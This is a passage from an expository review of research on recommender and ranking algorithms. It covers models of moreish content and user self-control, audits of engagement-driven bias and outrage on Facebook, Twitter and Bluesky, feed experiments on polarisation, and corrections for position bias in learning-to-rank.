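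Engagement is a fairly safe guide if no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly the same value. Kleinberg and colleagues put a limit on how much the user can then lose. Suppose that moreishness never exceeds m, that the average value of any content is within d of some typical value v₀, and that a session with the best content for the user would last L* items. Giving her the most engaging content instead costs her at most

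2dL* + m(v₀ + d)/(1 − m)

Suppose that v₀ is 3, d is 0.1 and L* is 5, and that the best content is worth about 10 to her. If m is 0.1, she loses at most about 1.3. If m is 0.5, she could lose up to 4.1. If m is 0.9, the limit is 28.9, which is more than the best content is worth to her, so the result guarantees nothing. Small differences in value also matter more in long sessions, because the loss on each item adds up.

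A company cannot verify these conditions from session lengths. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest surveying some users after their sessions, or changing the design and watching what happens. Autoplay, for example, starts the next video before the viewer has decided to watch it, which should make any video more moreish. If it lengthens viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of science videos, gossip is probably the more moreish of the two. This inference relies on the designer's understanding of how autoplay affects people, which the designer cannot get from the viewing data.

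### Testing the assumptions

Kleinberg and colleagues prove their results mathematically and do not estimate p, q or v for any real platform. How far the results apply to real feeds depends on whether the model's assumptions hold there.

In the model, items are independent of one another and the feed does not adapt to the user. The paper justifies keeping moreishness, p, constant because a session is short compared with the stock of content, so the last items in it resemble the first. But an algorithm that reacts to what someone has just watched could find more of whatever is keeping her there. Suppose moreishness is 0.5 while she still wants to watch but rises to 0.8 once the overrun has begun. The expected overrun is then 2.5 items, compared with 1 if moreishness stays at 0.5. The feed of science and gossip would also lose its protection, because gossip would tend to follow gossip.

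In the basic model, her interest also ends all at once. Kleinberg and colleagues work out a variant in which it fades, with each item worth a fixed fraction of the one before. Suppose v starts at 3 and falls by 20% with each item, and W is 1. With no moreishness, she leaves after five items. At a moreishness of 0.5, she looks at six on average. Just above 0.53, she starts trying to leave one item earlier because she foresees the overrun, and the average session falls from 6.1 items to 5.1 before it lengthens again. She gives up the platform at the same point as before, when p passes 10/11. The main conclusion still holds. A company might even be able to use the dips as a sign that something is wrong, though they would be hard to see in an average over users who reach them at different points.

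*Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) makes a user's interest depend on past consumption as well, so that it falls as she keeps consuming. Without this limit, a reliably good recommender would raise her activity forever, because in the model she interacts more often when the recommendations are good enough. With it, she can tire from consuming too much good content, which cannot happen in the basic two-selves model.

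The two-selves model also assumes that people foresee their own weakness. The user need not know p or q, but she must correctly estimate what a visit is worth to her. The platform then cannot push her utility below zero without losing her. A user who didn't expect to overrun would lack this protection. In the original example, a moreishness of 0.95 would keep her for 24 items and leave her 9 units worse off than if she had stayed away, but she would return the next day expecting to gain 10. A company could then raise engagement without limit and no one would quit.

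Real people probably fall somewhere in between. *Recommended Selves* (2026), a philosophical paper, cites an experiment in which Allcott, Gentzkow and Song let people set phone screen-time limits that they could not easily override. The researchers concluded that people consume more digital media than they would have chosen in advance. Anyone who sets such a limit foresees some weakness, but may still underestimate it. Foresight also doesn't help when a person comes across a video someone shared in another app, because her deliberate self had no chance to decline the visit.

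In the model, the impulsive self affects how long the person stays, but its enjoyment does not count towards her utility. If it did count, and each overrun item gave her enjoyment worth 0.5, a visit at the quitting point of 10/11 would be worth 5 rather than 0. *Recommended Selves* would side with the deliberate self, since it objects that behavioural signals correlate poorly with users' second-order desires (their desires about what to desire). But whether impulses deserve some weight is a question of values, which the model settles by assumption.

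Finally, the two-selves model assumes that the user starts every session afresh, unchanged by past use. In Becker and Murphy's model, by contrast, accumulated past consumption alters what an addict wants today. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that moreishness is therefore not the same as addiction, and that habits may play a major part in overconsumption.

Her alternatives never change either, although they may include other platforms competing for her time. *Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement* (2024) gives an invented example in which a user who doesn't open Instagram for a day may get hooked on a competitor, which halves the chance that she opens Instagram the next day. When the competitors become more addictive, the policy that gets Instagram the most engagement becomes more addictive too, and she uses Instagram more often.

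### Choosing between items and alternatives

The other things a person could be doing matter even more in the model that Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025) propose in *Recommendation and Temptation*. It describes which item she chooses, whereas Kleinberg and colleagues model how long she stays. Anwar and colleagues think their model suits YouTube and Netflix better than X or Instagram, where seeing a post is almost the same as consuming it.

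Each item has an enrichment, which is what the person gains from consuming it, and a temptation, which is its immediate appeal. Both can differ from person to person. She picks the option with the highest choice score:

choice score = λ × enrichment + (1 − λ) × temptation

Here λ is the weight she gives to enrichment when choosing. She can also pick an outside option, something to do away from the platform. The table adapts examples from the paper, using invented numbers and setting λ to 0.25.

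| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informational video on language models | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Popular science show | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Cat video | 1 | 8 | 6.25 |
| Outside option: online gambling | 0 | 6 | 4.5 |
| Outside option: exam preparation | 9 | 0 | 2.25 |

If the person would otherwise gamble, the science show is the best recommendation, because it is tempting enough for her to choose and still does her some good. She would ignore the informational video and gamble, and if the cat video were also on the list, she would pick it over the show. For a student who ought to be preparing for an exam, the platform should recommend the informational video. He would choose the science show over his notes, but he will turn down the informational video and go back to work.

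Anwar and colleagues want to maximise the enrichment that people actually get, on or off the platform. They prove that the best strategy is to recommend, in each round, the single item that gives the highest expected enrichment once the outside option is taken into account. If outside options' enrichment is unrelated to their choice scores, an item's expected enrichment is

P × (enrichment of the item) + (1 − P) × (average enrichment of the outside options)

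where P is the chance that she chooses the item. There is no need to plan ahead, even though an item that she has consumed is no longer available later. The proof assumes that the platform knows everything about the person and her alternatives except which outside option she has at that moment.

Real platforms know much less. Anwar and colleagues would estimate enrichment and temptation by comparing clicks with ratings, assuming that people give enrichment more weight when rating something than when choosing it. The platform would also have to learn how enriching people's alternatives are on average, perhaps from brief surveys.

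In simulations with 1,000 artificial users and 250 items, this approach outperformed four simpler ones, even when it had to estimate everything from past behaviour. When users' alternatives were tempting but of little value, recommending by clicks or temptation alone did better than recommending by ratings or enrichment alone. An algorithm that caters only to impulses can serve people better than one that offers only what is good for them, if people would skip the good items and do something worse instead.

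The evidence from real data is weaker than it appears. Anwar and colleagues used MovieLens, a collection of 32 million film ratings, which does not record what people were offered or what they turned down. They simulated both from the dates of the ratings and assumed that ratings reflect enrichment alone. They then treated the resulting estimates as the ground truth in a simulation, where their algorithm did best. No real person chose a film from the algorithm's recommendations, and the test did not show whether people choose in the way the model assumes.

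### Learning from return visits

Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues at FAIR, Meta's AI research laboratory, extend the two-selves model more directly in *System-2 Recommenders* (2024). They object to the model's all-or-nothing rule for quitting, because people who are less satisfied may instead come back less often. They therefore infer utility from when people return and ignore how long they stay.

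In their model, each session makes the person more likely to return, in two ways. The impulsive effect is strong at first but soon fades, while the effect of having found the session useful lasts longer. Her rate of visits at any moment is

r = μ + Σ (a₁β₁e^(−β₁s) + a₂β₂e^(−β₂s))

The sum runs over all her earlier sessions, s is the time since each one, and μ is the rate at which she would visit anyway. On average, a session prompts a₁ further visits through impulse and a₂ through usefulness, and these two effects fade at rates β₁ and β₂. β₁ is assumed to be larger than β₂, so the effect of impulse fades faster.

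Suppose that an evening of gossip has an a₁ of 0.4 and an a₂ of 0.1, and an evening of tutorials has the reverse. Each leads to an average of 0.5 further visits. If β₁ is 4 and β₂ is 1, as in most of Agarwal and colleagues' simulations, and time is measured in days, most of the visits due to gossip come within a day. After the first day, the tutorials lead to another 0.15 visits on average, and the gossip to only 0.04. The timing of visits therefore contains information that session length does not.

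Agarwal and colleagues prove that the two effects can be told apart with enough data if they fade at different speeds and the person has seen sufficiently varied content. Their proof also requires that what the platform shows her doesn't depend on when she visited before. A ranking algorithm that updates itself after every visit would break this condition. In their simulations, recommending by estimated utility served users much better than recommending by engagement, but they generated the simulated users' visits from the same model.

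The method separates impulse from usefulness only because it assumes that impulses fade faster. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that they do because people get bored with content that is merely moreish. They leave out long-term addiction, in which someone may keep coming back whatever her last visit was like. The method could wrongly count a months-long habit of opening the app as satisfaction.

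## Whether ranking algorithms amplify automatic behaviour

In the models above, impulses keep people in a session or bring them back for another. Automatic behaviour may also distort what a feed contains, even for someone who stops when she means to. Since 2023, researchers have looked for this effect in the laboratory and on Facebook, X and Bluesky.

### The hypothesis

Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023), in *Automating Automaticity*, study people's bias towards their own group. They predict that a ranking algorithm will favour the user's own group more if it learns from fast reactions than from slower ones. To confirm this, researchers would need to show that the preference in a feed is larger where the user's behaviour is more automatic. Finding only that a preference exists would not be enough, because people may prefer their own group even when they choose slowly.

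In their model, a reader values a post at u, and the chance that she engages with it is

P = 1/(1 + e^(−u(1 − bg)))

Here g is 1 if the post comes from the out-group and 0 if it doesn't, and b is the reader's bias, which is larger when she reacts quickly. Suppose that u is 1 for every post, so that she engages with 73% of posts from her own group. If b is 0.1 when she takes her time, she engages with 71% of out-group posts. If b rises to 0.4 when she hurries, the figure falls to 65%. She values all the posts equally, but an algorithm with data only on her hurried behaviour would rank out-group posts lower. (The formula suits only posts that she would rather see than not. With a negative u, the same bias would make her more likely to engage with the out-group.)

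Ranking can also turn a slight bias into a large one. Suppose a feed has ten own-group and ten out-group posts that are otherwise alike, and the reader clicks on 20% of the own-group posts and 19% of the out-group posts. An algorithm that ranks posts by her exact probability of clicking will place all ten own-group posts at the top. Real posts differ in many other ways, which dilutes this effect. Algorithms also pool data from many users, so a reader with no bias of her own can get a feed that reflects other people's biases.

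Several findings would count against the hypothesis. If people were just as biased when they took their time, speed would not be the cause. If a user's feed is full of angry posts because she follows angry accounts, she probably chose those accounts with some thought. She might also follow a mixture of accounts and like their angrier posts best, in which case an algorithm that puts those posts first is giving her what she wants. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll et al., 2023) cites YouTube as a warning. Studies found that viewers often reached extreme channels through their own subscriptions or through links on other sites, after many people had blamed YouTube's recommendations for leading viewers to extreme videos.

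### Choosing films in a hurry

Agan and colleagues first tested the hypothesis in an online experiment with 981 Americans, who each chose four films from a list of 42. Every film came with a real review under an invented name that suggested the recommender's race and gender, such as "Amanda A." The researchers assigned the names at random, so recommenders of the participant's own race or gender were no more likely than others to recommend a good film.

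About half the participants had five minutes, with a warning that this was not much time and a clock that counted down in milliseconds. The rest had fifteen minutes and were told this was plenty. On average, the rushed participants took less than four minutes and the others less than six, so the treatment seems to have worked more through pressure than through an actual shortage of time.

The researchers then trained one algorithm on the rushed choices and another on the unrushed ones, and had both rank the films for participants whose choices they had left out of the training data. They repeated the experiment with 753 white men to make the out-group simpler to define. The table shows how many percentage points more often people chose a film with an own-group recommender, and how much higher the algorithm ranked such films.

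| Experiment | Condition | Advantage in people's choices | Advantage in the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Unrushed | 1.4 points | 1.0 slots |
| First | Rushed | 3.1 points | 2.7 slots |
| Second | Unrushed | 0.8 points | 1.9 slots |
| Second | Rushed | 0.5 points | 3.3 slots |

The first experiment supports the hypothesis. Rushing more than doubled the advantage, whether the unrushed figure is 1.4 points or the 0.9 given in the paper's regression table, and the ranking changed accordingly.

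In the second experiment, rushing did not increase the bias in people's choices, and neither of the two small gaps was statistically significant. Yet the algorithm trained on rushed choices favoured people's own group more. Agan and colleagues take this as evidence that an algorithm can bring out a bias too slight to detect in the choices themselves, because averaging over many similar choices removes much of the noise.

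The gap in the algorithm's rankings could also come from chance, because an algorithm that learns from a limited sample also learns chance patterns in it. If rushed participants happened to pick a few more films with own-group recommenders, the algorithm would apply that pattern consistently to everyone, and the gap would look statistically solid. Such a ranking would still disadvantage some users. But the second experiment gives little support to the claim that hurry made people more biased, so the evidence for that claim comes mainly from the first.

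A third experiment tested whether a biased ranking makes people's choices more biased. Another 757 white men chose films in a hurry, either from a randomly ordered list or from one ranked by the algorithm trained on the second experiment's rushed choices. That algorithm placed films with own-group recommenders about eight slots higher, roughly the same boost it gave films in the participant's favourite genre. The own-group advantage in people's choices rose from less than one percentage point to about four. Agan and colleagues call this a "double penalty", since people's own bias and the low position both make them less likely to choose films with out-group recommenders. The instructions may explain part of the rise, because they told participants with the ranked list that the films they would probably like most came first.

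### Two Facebook algorithms

To test the hypothesis outside the laboratory, Agan and colleagues compared Facebook's News Feed algorithm, which ranks posts, with its People You May Know algorithm, which suggests new friends. In a survey of 300 people, respondents said they put more thought into adding a friend than into reacting to a post, so if the hypothesis is right, News Feed should be more biased.

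The researchers recruited 662 American Facebook users and interviewed each one by video call. Users scrolled through the first 60 posts in their feeds and rated how much they wanted to see each post made by a person, from 1 ("can skip") to 7 ("definitely want to see"). The interviewer noted each poster's apparent race. About two thirds of the users also went through 60 friend suggestions and rated how familiar each person was.

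In a list of 60 posts, News Feed placed those from people of the user's own race 1.19 slots higher than posts from others that she had rated equally. A post that she rated one standard deviation higher was only 1.69 slots further up, so a shared race affected a post's position about 70% as much as a one-standard-deviation difference in how much she wanted to see it. Her ratings themselves showed no clear preference for her own race. There was no detectable bias in friend suggestions.

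The hypothesis predicts this pattern, but the two algorithms differ in much more than how automatic the behaviour behind their data is. Agan and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isolates the cause less cleanly than the laboratory experiment does. The American participants were also young, mostly female and about 40% Asian. Weighting the results to match the US population leaves the News Feed estimate unchanged, but it makes the estimate for friend suggestions too imprecise to rule out a bias as large as News Feed's.

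Agan and colleagues think it unlikely that users hid a preference for their own race when giving ratings, because participants did not know the study concerned race, and none of the 50 asked to guess its purpose mentioned race. They also argue that people hiding such a preference would have hidden it in both halves of the study. This argument is weaker, because users rated friend suggestions only by familiarity, which gave them much less reason to hide a preference than rating posts by how much they wanted to see them.

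The researchers also looked for the double penalty on Facebook. People of the user's own race made 44.7% of the posts the user most wanted to see, 50.5% of the first ten posts in the feed, and 59.9% of the posts the user had recently reacted to or commented on. The last figure comes from only 102 users and is almost the same as the own-race share of all posts by people in the audit (60.1%). The increase may therefore be partly due to differences in which posts each figure includes.

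In India, Agan and colleagues repeated the audit with about 200 users and defined groups by religion. Among posts that a user had rated equally, News Feed placed those by people of the user's own religion 1.11 slots higher than those by others, but own-religion posts were not significantly more likely to reach the top ten. The researchers again detected no bias in friend suggestions, though with fewer users they could have missed a moderate one.

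Published descriptions of the Indian result differ on who was affected. Agan and colleagues say in their abstract that Muslims were less likely to be shown Hindu friends' posts, but in their introduction they say that the bias ran both ways. The University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute also says in its summary that it ran both ways. The estimate pools Hindu and Muslim users and counts any post by someone of the same religion as own-group. It shows that own-religion posts ranked higher on average, which could be true whether the bias affected both groups or only one.

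### Anger on Twitter

Milli and colleagues designed their audit of Twitter to address the objection that users choose what they see. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users and collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each of them. As a baseline that already reflected each user's choices of whom to follow, they also collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts that user followed. Users then read all the tweets in random order, without being told which list they came from, and answered questions about each, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

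The table shows how the algorithm's selection differed from the newest tweets, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political out-group | +0.24 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Reader's view of her political out-group | −0.17 |
| Stated value, all tweets | +0.06 |
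| Stated value, political tweets only | −0.18 |

The increase in anger was the largest effect, and it was larger still among political tweets, at 0.75. Milli and colleagues had expected the algorithm to make readers happier and less angry, because platforms test whether their algorithms bring users back. Readers did feel a little happier, but they also felt angrier, sadder and more anxious.

The most direct evidence on the hypothesis is that users said they valued the algorithm's political selections less than the newest political tweets. If the algorithm had picked out angry tweets because users liked them, users should have valued its selections more. Twitter's own tests had found that people spend more time on the platform with the algorithm than without it, so revealed and stated preferences conflicted on politics. Users slightly preferred the algorithm's choices for tweets in general,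 so it presumably did better on other subjects.

The audit shows that users' behaviour differs from their stated preferences, but it does not show that automatic behaviour is the reason. Twitter's algorithm at the time predicted ten kinds of engagement, from retweeting to lingering on a tweet for two minutes, and nobody measured how much thought users put into each. A woman who spends ten minutes writing a reply to a politician she despises is acting deliberately, even if she says she would rather not see more of him.

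Users may also have answered the survey without much thought. Each had to judge about twenty tweets in a row, and Milli and colleagues acknowledge that some may have grown tired, though they excluded people who failed attention checks. They found similar results when they had GPT-4 rate the tweets' emotions and partisanship, but GPT-4 could not check the users' own preferences.

### When people want to see their own side

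Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed based on what users said they wanted. From the twenty or so tweets each user had rated, they kept the ten she valued most. These tweets were less angry and less partisan than Twitter's own selection, and fewer were hostile to a political side. Most of the improvement came from dropping tweets by the user's political opponents. Hostility towards her own side fell, but hostility towards the other side stayed about the same.

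This seems to conflict with the Facebook audit, in which users had no clear preference for posts by people of their own race, so a feed that followed their ratings would have been less biased than News Feed. On Twitter, a feed that followed users' ratings would have been more one-sided than the algorithm's.

The two results conflict only if every preference for one's own group is automatic. Milli and colleagues suggest that political preferences may be partly deliberate. Many people would be dismayed to learn that their feed was hiding their Black friends' holiday photographs, but fewer would mind missing the other party's views on immigration, and they could explain why. The studies also defined groups differently. One used the race of the person posting, regardless of the post's content, while the other used the political leaning of the tweet itself, which gave the reader an obvious reason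 to like or dislike it.

The small pool of tweets may also have exaggerated the effect. Twitter's own algorithm had selected half of the pool, which may have contained few courteous tweets from the other side. A platform can choose from far more tweets. When Milli and colleagues broke ties between equally valued tweets in favour of those without out-group hostility, the feed contained much less hostility and was not more one-sided. Users could answer only "yes", "indifferent" or "no", so ties were probably common and the rule could affect many choices between tweets.

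If political loyalty is deliberate, training an algorithm on slower behaviour would correct only some biases, and might strengthen those that people endorse on reflection.

### Learning from an unrepresentative feed

A feed can also give its user a false impression of other people. Milli and colleagues describe a 2023 theory by William Brady, a psychologist at Northwestern University, and his colleagues. According to the theory, people learn how to behave by watching others, and they pay special attention to information that is prestigious, moral or emotional, or that concerns their own group. This may once have been a good way to learn, but algorithms that optimise for attention fill feeds with such information, which leads people to think it is more typical than it is.

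*Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning*, a preprint, reports four tests on a simulated social network with 7,295 participants in total. Ranking by engagement increased the share of moral and emotional political posts that favoured the reader's own side. Participants then overestimated how normal it was to post such content, and this was linked to a greater intention to post it themselves. An algorithm designed to favour posts that bridge divisions reduced this content but made participants underestimate how common some of it was.

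Brady and colleagues next ran an experiment, published in *Nature* in 2026, on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build their own feeds. According to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*, they randomly assigned 2,000 Democrats and Republicans to one of three feeds for the eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election. The first ranked posts by predicted engagement, the second showed the newest posts first, and the third, which the researchers designed, reduced the influence of the most extreme users.

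The engagement feed increased moral outrage and political content by roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it, compared with the newest-first feed. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), an article from the same university's business school, gives the increase in political posts after the election as 57.3%. The figures may refer to different measures. Compared with users of the newest-first feed, users of the engagement feed also thought people in their network were more hostile to the other party.

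The effect on perceived norms surprised the researchers, and Northwestern University's two accounts of it contradict each other. One quotes Brady as saying that users underestimated how inappropriate others found toxic posts, which would mean that they thought their network more tolerant than it was. The other, in Kellogg Insight, says that they thought it less tolerant than it was. The second account is more likely to be right, because the theory would have predicted that users would overestimate tolerance, and the opposite result would explain the researchers' surprise. It also fits Brady's explanation that toxic posts often attract angry objections, which lead readers who see them to conclude that most people disapprove.

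The engagement feed did not significantly change how participants posted, liked or shared, and hardly any of them interacted with toxic posts. This suggests that outrage can fill someone's feed without any impulsive behaviour of their own. A small group posts extreme material and reacts to it, the algorithm counts the reactions, and the posts spread to people who would never have interacted with them. Those people's feeds reflect other users' impulses, or perhaps their considered opinions. Muting posts or clicking more carefully would do little to change what the algorithm learns from everyone else.

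Users of the researchers' own feed saw fewer toxic posts than users of the engagement feed, and after the election they said they enjoyed Bluesky more. Kellogg Insight says the researchers' feed only made the most extreme accounts less prominent, without judging content. Northwestern's release says it also made toxic posts less likely to appear, which would mean that some of the fall in toxicity was built into the feed. Bluesky's users also lean left, and the engagement feed was the researchers' imitation of a commercial algorithm.

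The film experiment varied how automatic the behaviour behind the ranking was, but none of these field studies did. A platform could do so by training one version of its algorithm on pauses and likes and another on comments and articles read to the end. Agan and colleagues surveyed 576 adults about seven platforms, and people reported putting widely different amounts of thought into different actions on the same platform, so such a test should have enough contrast.

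### From feeds to attitudes

An algorithm can make a feed angrier without making its readers more hostile. During the 2020 US election, Andrew Guess and colleagues worked with Meta to replace the ranked feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. As *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) summarises the result, the political content of people's feeds changed substantially and they used the platforms less, but there was no detectable change in their political attitudes or affective polarisation (how much more warmly they felt towards their own party than towards the other). Related experiments with Meta that removed reshared posts or demoted like-minded sources did not change attitudes either.

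The findings conflict with the Twitter audit partly because the two studies measured different things. Milli and colleagues asked readers how they felt about the other side immediately after reading a tweet. Guess and colleagues asked about general attitudes, up to three months after the change. Irritation at a tweet can fade within days and leave a reader's general attitudes much as they were.

*Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* makes a different criticism of the Facebook study, that Guess and colleagues did not account for emergency changes to the feed. Facebook made these changes after the election to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. If the ranked feed was milder than usual for part of the experiment, the comparison would understate its normal effect. However, this criticism concerns exposure to misinformation, and it is uncertain how far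 it applies to polarisation.

Gauthier and colleagues offer another explanation for the lack of change, based on an experiment on X in the summer of 2023. They paid 4,965 American users to stay on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Users who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one used X more, and their views on policy and current events became more conservative, by 0.12 standard deviations on an overall index. Switching the other way had no comparable effect.

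The reason seems to be that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was switched off. An experiment that only switches an algorithm off would therefore miss some of the effects it had already had. But about three quarters of users had been on the algorithmic feed to begin with, and those who had chosen the chronological feed may be different kinds of people, which could also explain some of the difference.

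Because of this lasting effect on whom people follow, the Twitter audit may also underestimate the algorithm's effect on anger and hostility. Its baseline was the newest tweets from accounts that users followed, and users had found some of those accounts through the algorithm.

Persistence cannot explain all of the results. Switching the algorithm on or off did not change affective polarisation in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment, and the estimates were precise. The hypothesis about automatic behaviour also does not predict a shift in conservative opinion. That shift may have more to do with which accounts were active and popular on X, or with how the company designed its algorithm.

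Experiments that change the mixture of posts more selectively have had some effect on polarisation. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to move hostile partisan posts down in people's X feeds. After ten days, the gap between users' feelings towards the two parties had narrowed by 2.1 degrees on a 100-degree scale. Switching to a chronological feed is much less selective, because it removes all the algorithm's choices, not just the hostile ones, and still shows posts from the accounts a user follows, whether hostile or not.

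Stray and colleagues tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, X and Reddit, with 9,386 users over six months around the 2024 election. Most promoted posts that might reduce hostility, such as those that both Republicans and Democrats would find valuable, and one added news from reliable sources. Taken together, the rankings narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards the two parties by about 1.5 degrees. In the United States this gap has grown by an average of 0.6 degrees a year over recent decades, so the reduction equals about two and a half years of growth. On a broader index of polarisation, however, the effect was only 0.027 standard deviations, and the researchers found no change in well-being, empathy for the other side or knowledge of the news.

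The extension worked only on desktop computers, so participants still saw the ordinary feeds on their phones. Because everyone else's feeds stayed the same, people who write posts to attract engagement had no reason to write differently. Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform changed its ranking for everyone. That is plausible, but an experiment that changes the feeds of only scattered individuals cannot test it.

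Active use fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. Users with altered feeds reported slightly worse experiences than the control group, whereas those with the redesigned Bluesky feed had enjoyed themselves more. A less hostile feed can evidently keep people's attention, at least on some platforms, but users will not necessarily like it better.

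## Limited attention, position bias and the number of options

A ranking algorithm can serve someone badly even if she has perfect self-control, because she may never reach the item that would suit her best. Suppose someone needs a plumber and calls the second one in a list of search results. The fifth is cheaper and lives closer, but she stopped reading before she got that far. Moving the fifth plumber up the list would help her, but a reminder to take a break would not, because she has not given in to temptation.

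People stop reading a list when they run out of time or patience, or when they find something good enough, which Herbert Simon called "satisficing". Stopping early is often sensible, since finding a better plumber may not be worth the time and effort of reading the whole list. But it causes a problem for algorithms that learn from clicks, because when few people click on the fifth plumber, the rest may have preferred someone else or may never have read that far.

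### Position bias and its correction

Position bias is the tendency to click what is high on a list. As an example, *The Importance of Cognitive Biases in the Recommendation Ecosystem* (Schedl, Lesota and colleagues, 2024) cites a study in which people were more likely to vote for the science stories they saw first and last, with a much larger advantage for the first. The bias then enters the data that engineers use to train the next version of the algorithm.

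The usual correction starts from a simple model of a click:

P(click) = P(the person examines that position) × P(the item appeals to her once she examines it)

Suppose that all searchers see the top result and half click it, while only a quarter see the fifth result and 20% of all searchers click it.

| Result | Clicks per 1,000 searches | People who see it | Appeal | Corrected clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
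| First | 500 | 1,000 | 0.5 | 500 |
| Fifth | 200 | 250 | 0.8 | 800 |

The top result gets more than twice as many clicks as the fifth, but the fifth appeals to a far larger share of the people who see it. An algorithm trained on raw clicks would leave it in fifth place.

The calculation requires the examination rates, meaning how often people look at each position, which click records do not contain. Eye-tracking studies show that people look at high results more often than low ones, but a company cannot track the eyes of all its users. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, used random swaps instead. For some searches, the system swaps the top result with a lower one, such as the fifth. If people click top-ranked results 40% of the time when they stay in first place and 10% when they are moved to fifth, then people examine fifth place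 a quarter as often as first. Because the swaps are random, the results' average appeal is the same in both places and cancels out. The correction needs only this ratio, because multiplying every examination rate by the same number does not change which ranking comes out best.

Joachims and colleagues then weight each click by 1 divided by the examination rate of its position. In the example, a click on the fifth result counts four times. If people examine a position with probability p, a relevant result there gets into the data with probability p and then counts 1/p, so it counts once on average, whatever its position. They draw no conclusion from the absence of a click, because the person may not have wanted the result or may not have looked at it. The method still works with some mistaken clicks, as long as people who examine a result are more likely to click it if it is relevant.

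In simulations, an algorithm trained on uncorrected clicks hardly improved with more data, whereas one trained on corrected clicks approached the performance of an algorithm trained on complete relevance ratings. With little data, however, the corrected algorithm did worse than the uncorrected one, because a few clicks in rarely examined positions received very large weights. Capping the weights reduced this problem. Overestimating how often people look at low positions did little harm, while underestimating it could make the ranking worse.

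Joachims and colleagues also tried the method on a working search engine for scientific articles. They swapped results for a week to estimate how often people examined each position, and found that the rate fell to about 12% of the top position's. They then trained two rankers on three weeks of clicks, one with the correction and one without, and mixed their results into one list to compare how often people clicked each ranker's results. The corrected ranker won on 95 searches, lost on 60 and tied on 102. The trial was small and covered one specialised site, but the difference is larger than chance would readily explain.

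Deliberately swapping results makes them worse for the people who see them. In *Estimating Position Bias without Intrusive Interventions*, Agarwal, Zaitsev and colleagues (2018) avoided this by using the A/B tests that companies already run. When a test randomly assigns people to two rankers, and one puts a document second while the other puts it fifth, the effect is the same as a swap. On Google Drive's search, two rankers gave identical top-five lists for about three quarters of searches, but the remaining searches were enough to produce estimates close to those from deliberate swaps. Estimates that used the raw click rate at each position as the examination rate were far off.

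Position bias is the clearest case of engineers building a human limit into an algorithm. In the example of the man who ate ten crisps, an observer had one equation and two unknowns. Here, swapping results provides the second equation, because moving a result plausibly changes how many people see it and little else. But the correction recovers only what people would click if they saw everything. A headline that tempts everyone who sees it will score high on appeal, however much they regret reading the article.

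### Where the correction falls short

Moving a result can change how people judge it as well as whether they notice it, because they may trust a search engine to put good results first. If so, swapping two results measures the combined effect of attention and trust, and a single correction for position may not suit both good and bad results. An item's appeal also depends on its neighbours. Schedl and colleagues note that a decent item looks much less appealing next to an exceptional one.

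The largest public test used data from Baidu, the Chinese search company, covering more than 1.2 billion search sessions, along with experts' relevance ratings for about 7,000 queries. The first researchers to use the data found that four standard corrections for position bias did no better overall than ignoring it. Hager, Deffayet and colleagues (2024), in *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality*, had reason to doubt this, because in a preliminary check a random ordering scored higher than all the methods in the original comparison. They cleaned part of the data, re-estimated the position bias and found plenty of it near the top of the page. The corrections then reliably improved predictions of clicks, but they did not reliably improve the ranking as the experts judged it.

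Experts' ratings may not match what searchers want, so the corrected rankings could still have been better for users. The earlier trial on scientific articles measured success by clicks, so the two findings are compatible. But the Baidu result suggests that correcting for position can matter less than ordinary engineering choices. Hager and colleagues found that the training objective and the features describing each document made a much larger difference.

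Click data may also be unable to separate the effect of an item's position from the effect of its appeal. Many companies use "two-tower" models, in which one neural network estimates an item's relevance and a second estimates how likely people are to examine it. *Unidentified and Confounded?* (2025) points out that a production system may never show the same document in different positions. If one page is always first for a query, its clicks could be due to its quality or its position, and more searches will not show which. *A Control Function Framework for Mitigating Position Bias in Learning to Rank* (2025) presents a newer method that uses the part of an item's position that the ranking process leaves unexplained, instead of estimating examination rates. The paper reports gains over earlier corrections on benchmark and industrial data.

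### When popularity feeds on itself

If a ranking algorithm doesn't correct for position bias, a post that gets ahead by chance can stay ahead. Suppose that two equally good posts start tied, and people are 1.5 times as likely to click the upper one. The first visitor happens to choose post A, which moves to the top. Of the next 100 clicks, A gets about 60 and B about 40, so A stays there. Dividing A's clicks by 1.5 would give about 40, the same as B's.

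The top post's advantage over the bottom one grows with the number of posts. If each of 20 equally good posts is 1.5 times as likely to attract a click as the one below it, the top post gets a third of all clicks and the bottom one gets fewer than one in 6,000.

Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio (2025), in *Ranking for Engagement*, build a model of news on social media around this loop. People arrive one after another, see a ranked list and click on an item. They can tell from the list which side an item takes, but they learn how extreme or accurate it is only by opening it. They may then like or share it. The platform ranks items by

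popularity = clicks + η × (likes and shares)

where η is the extra weight that a like or share carries. The platform counts raw clicks and does not adjust for position.

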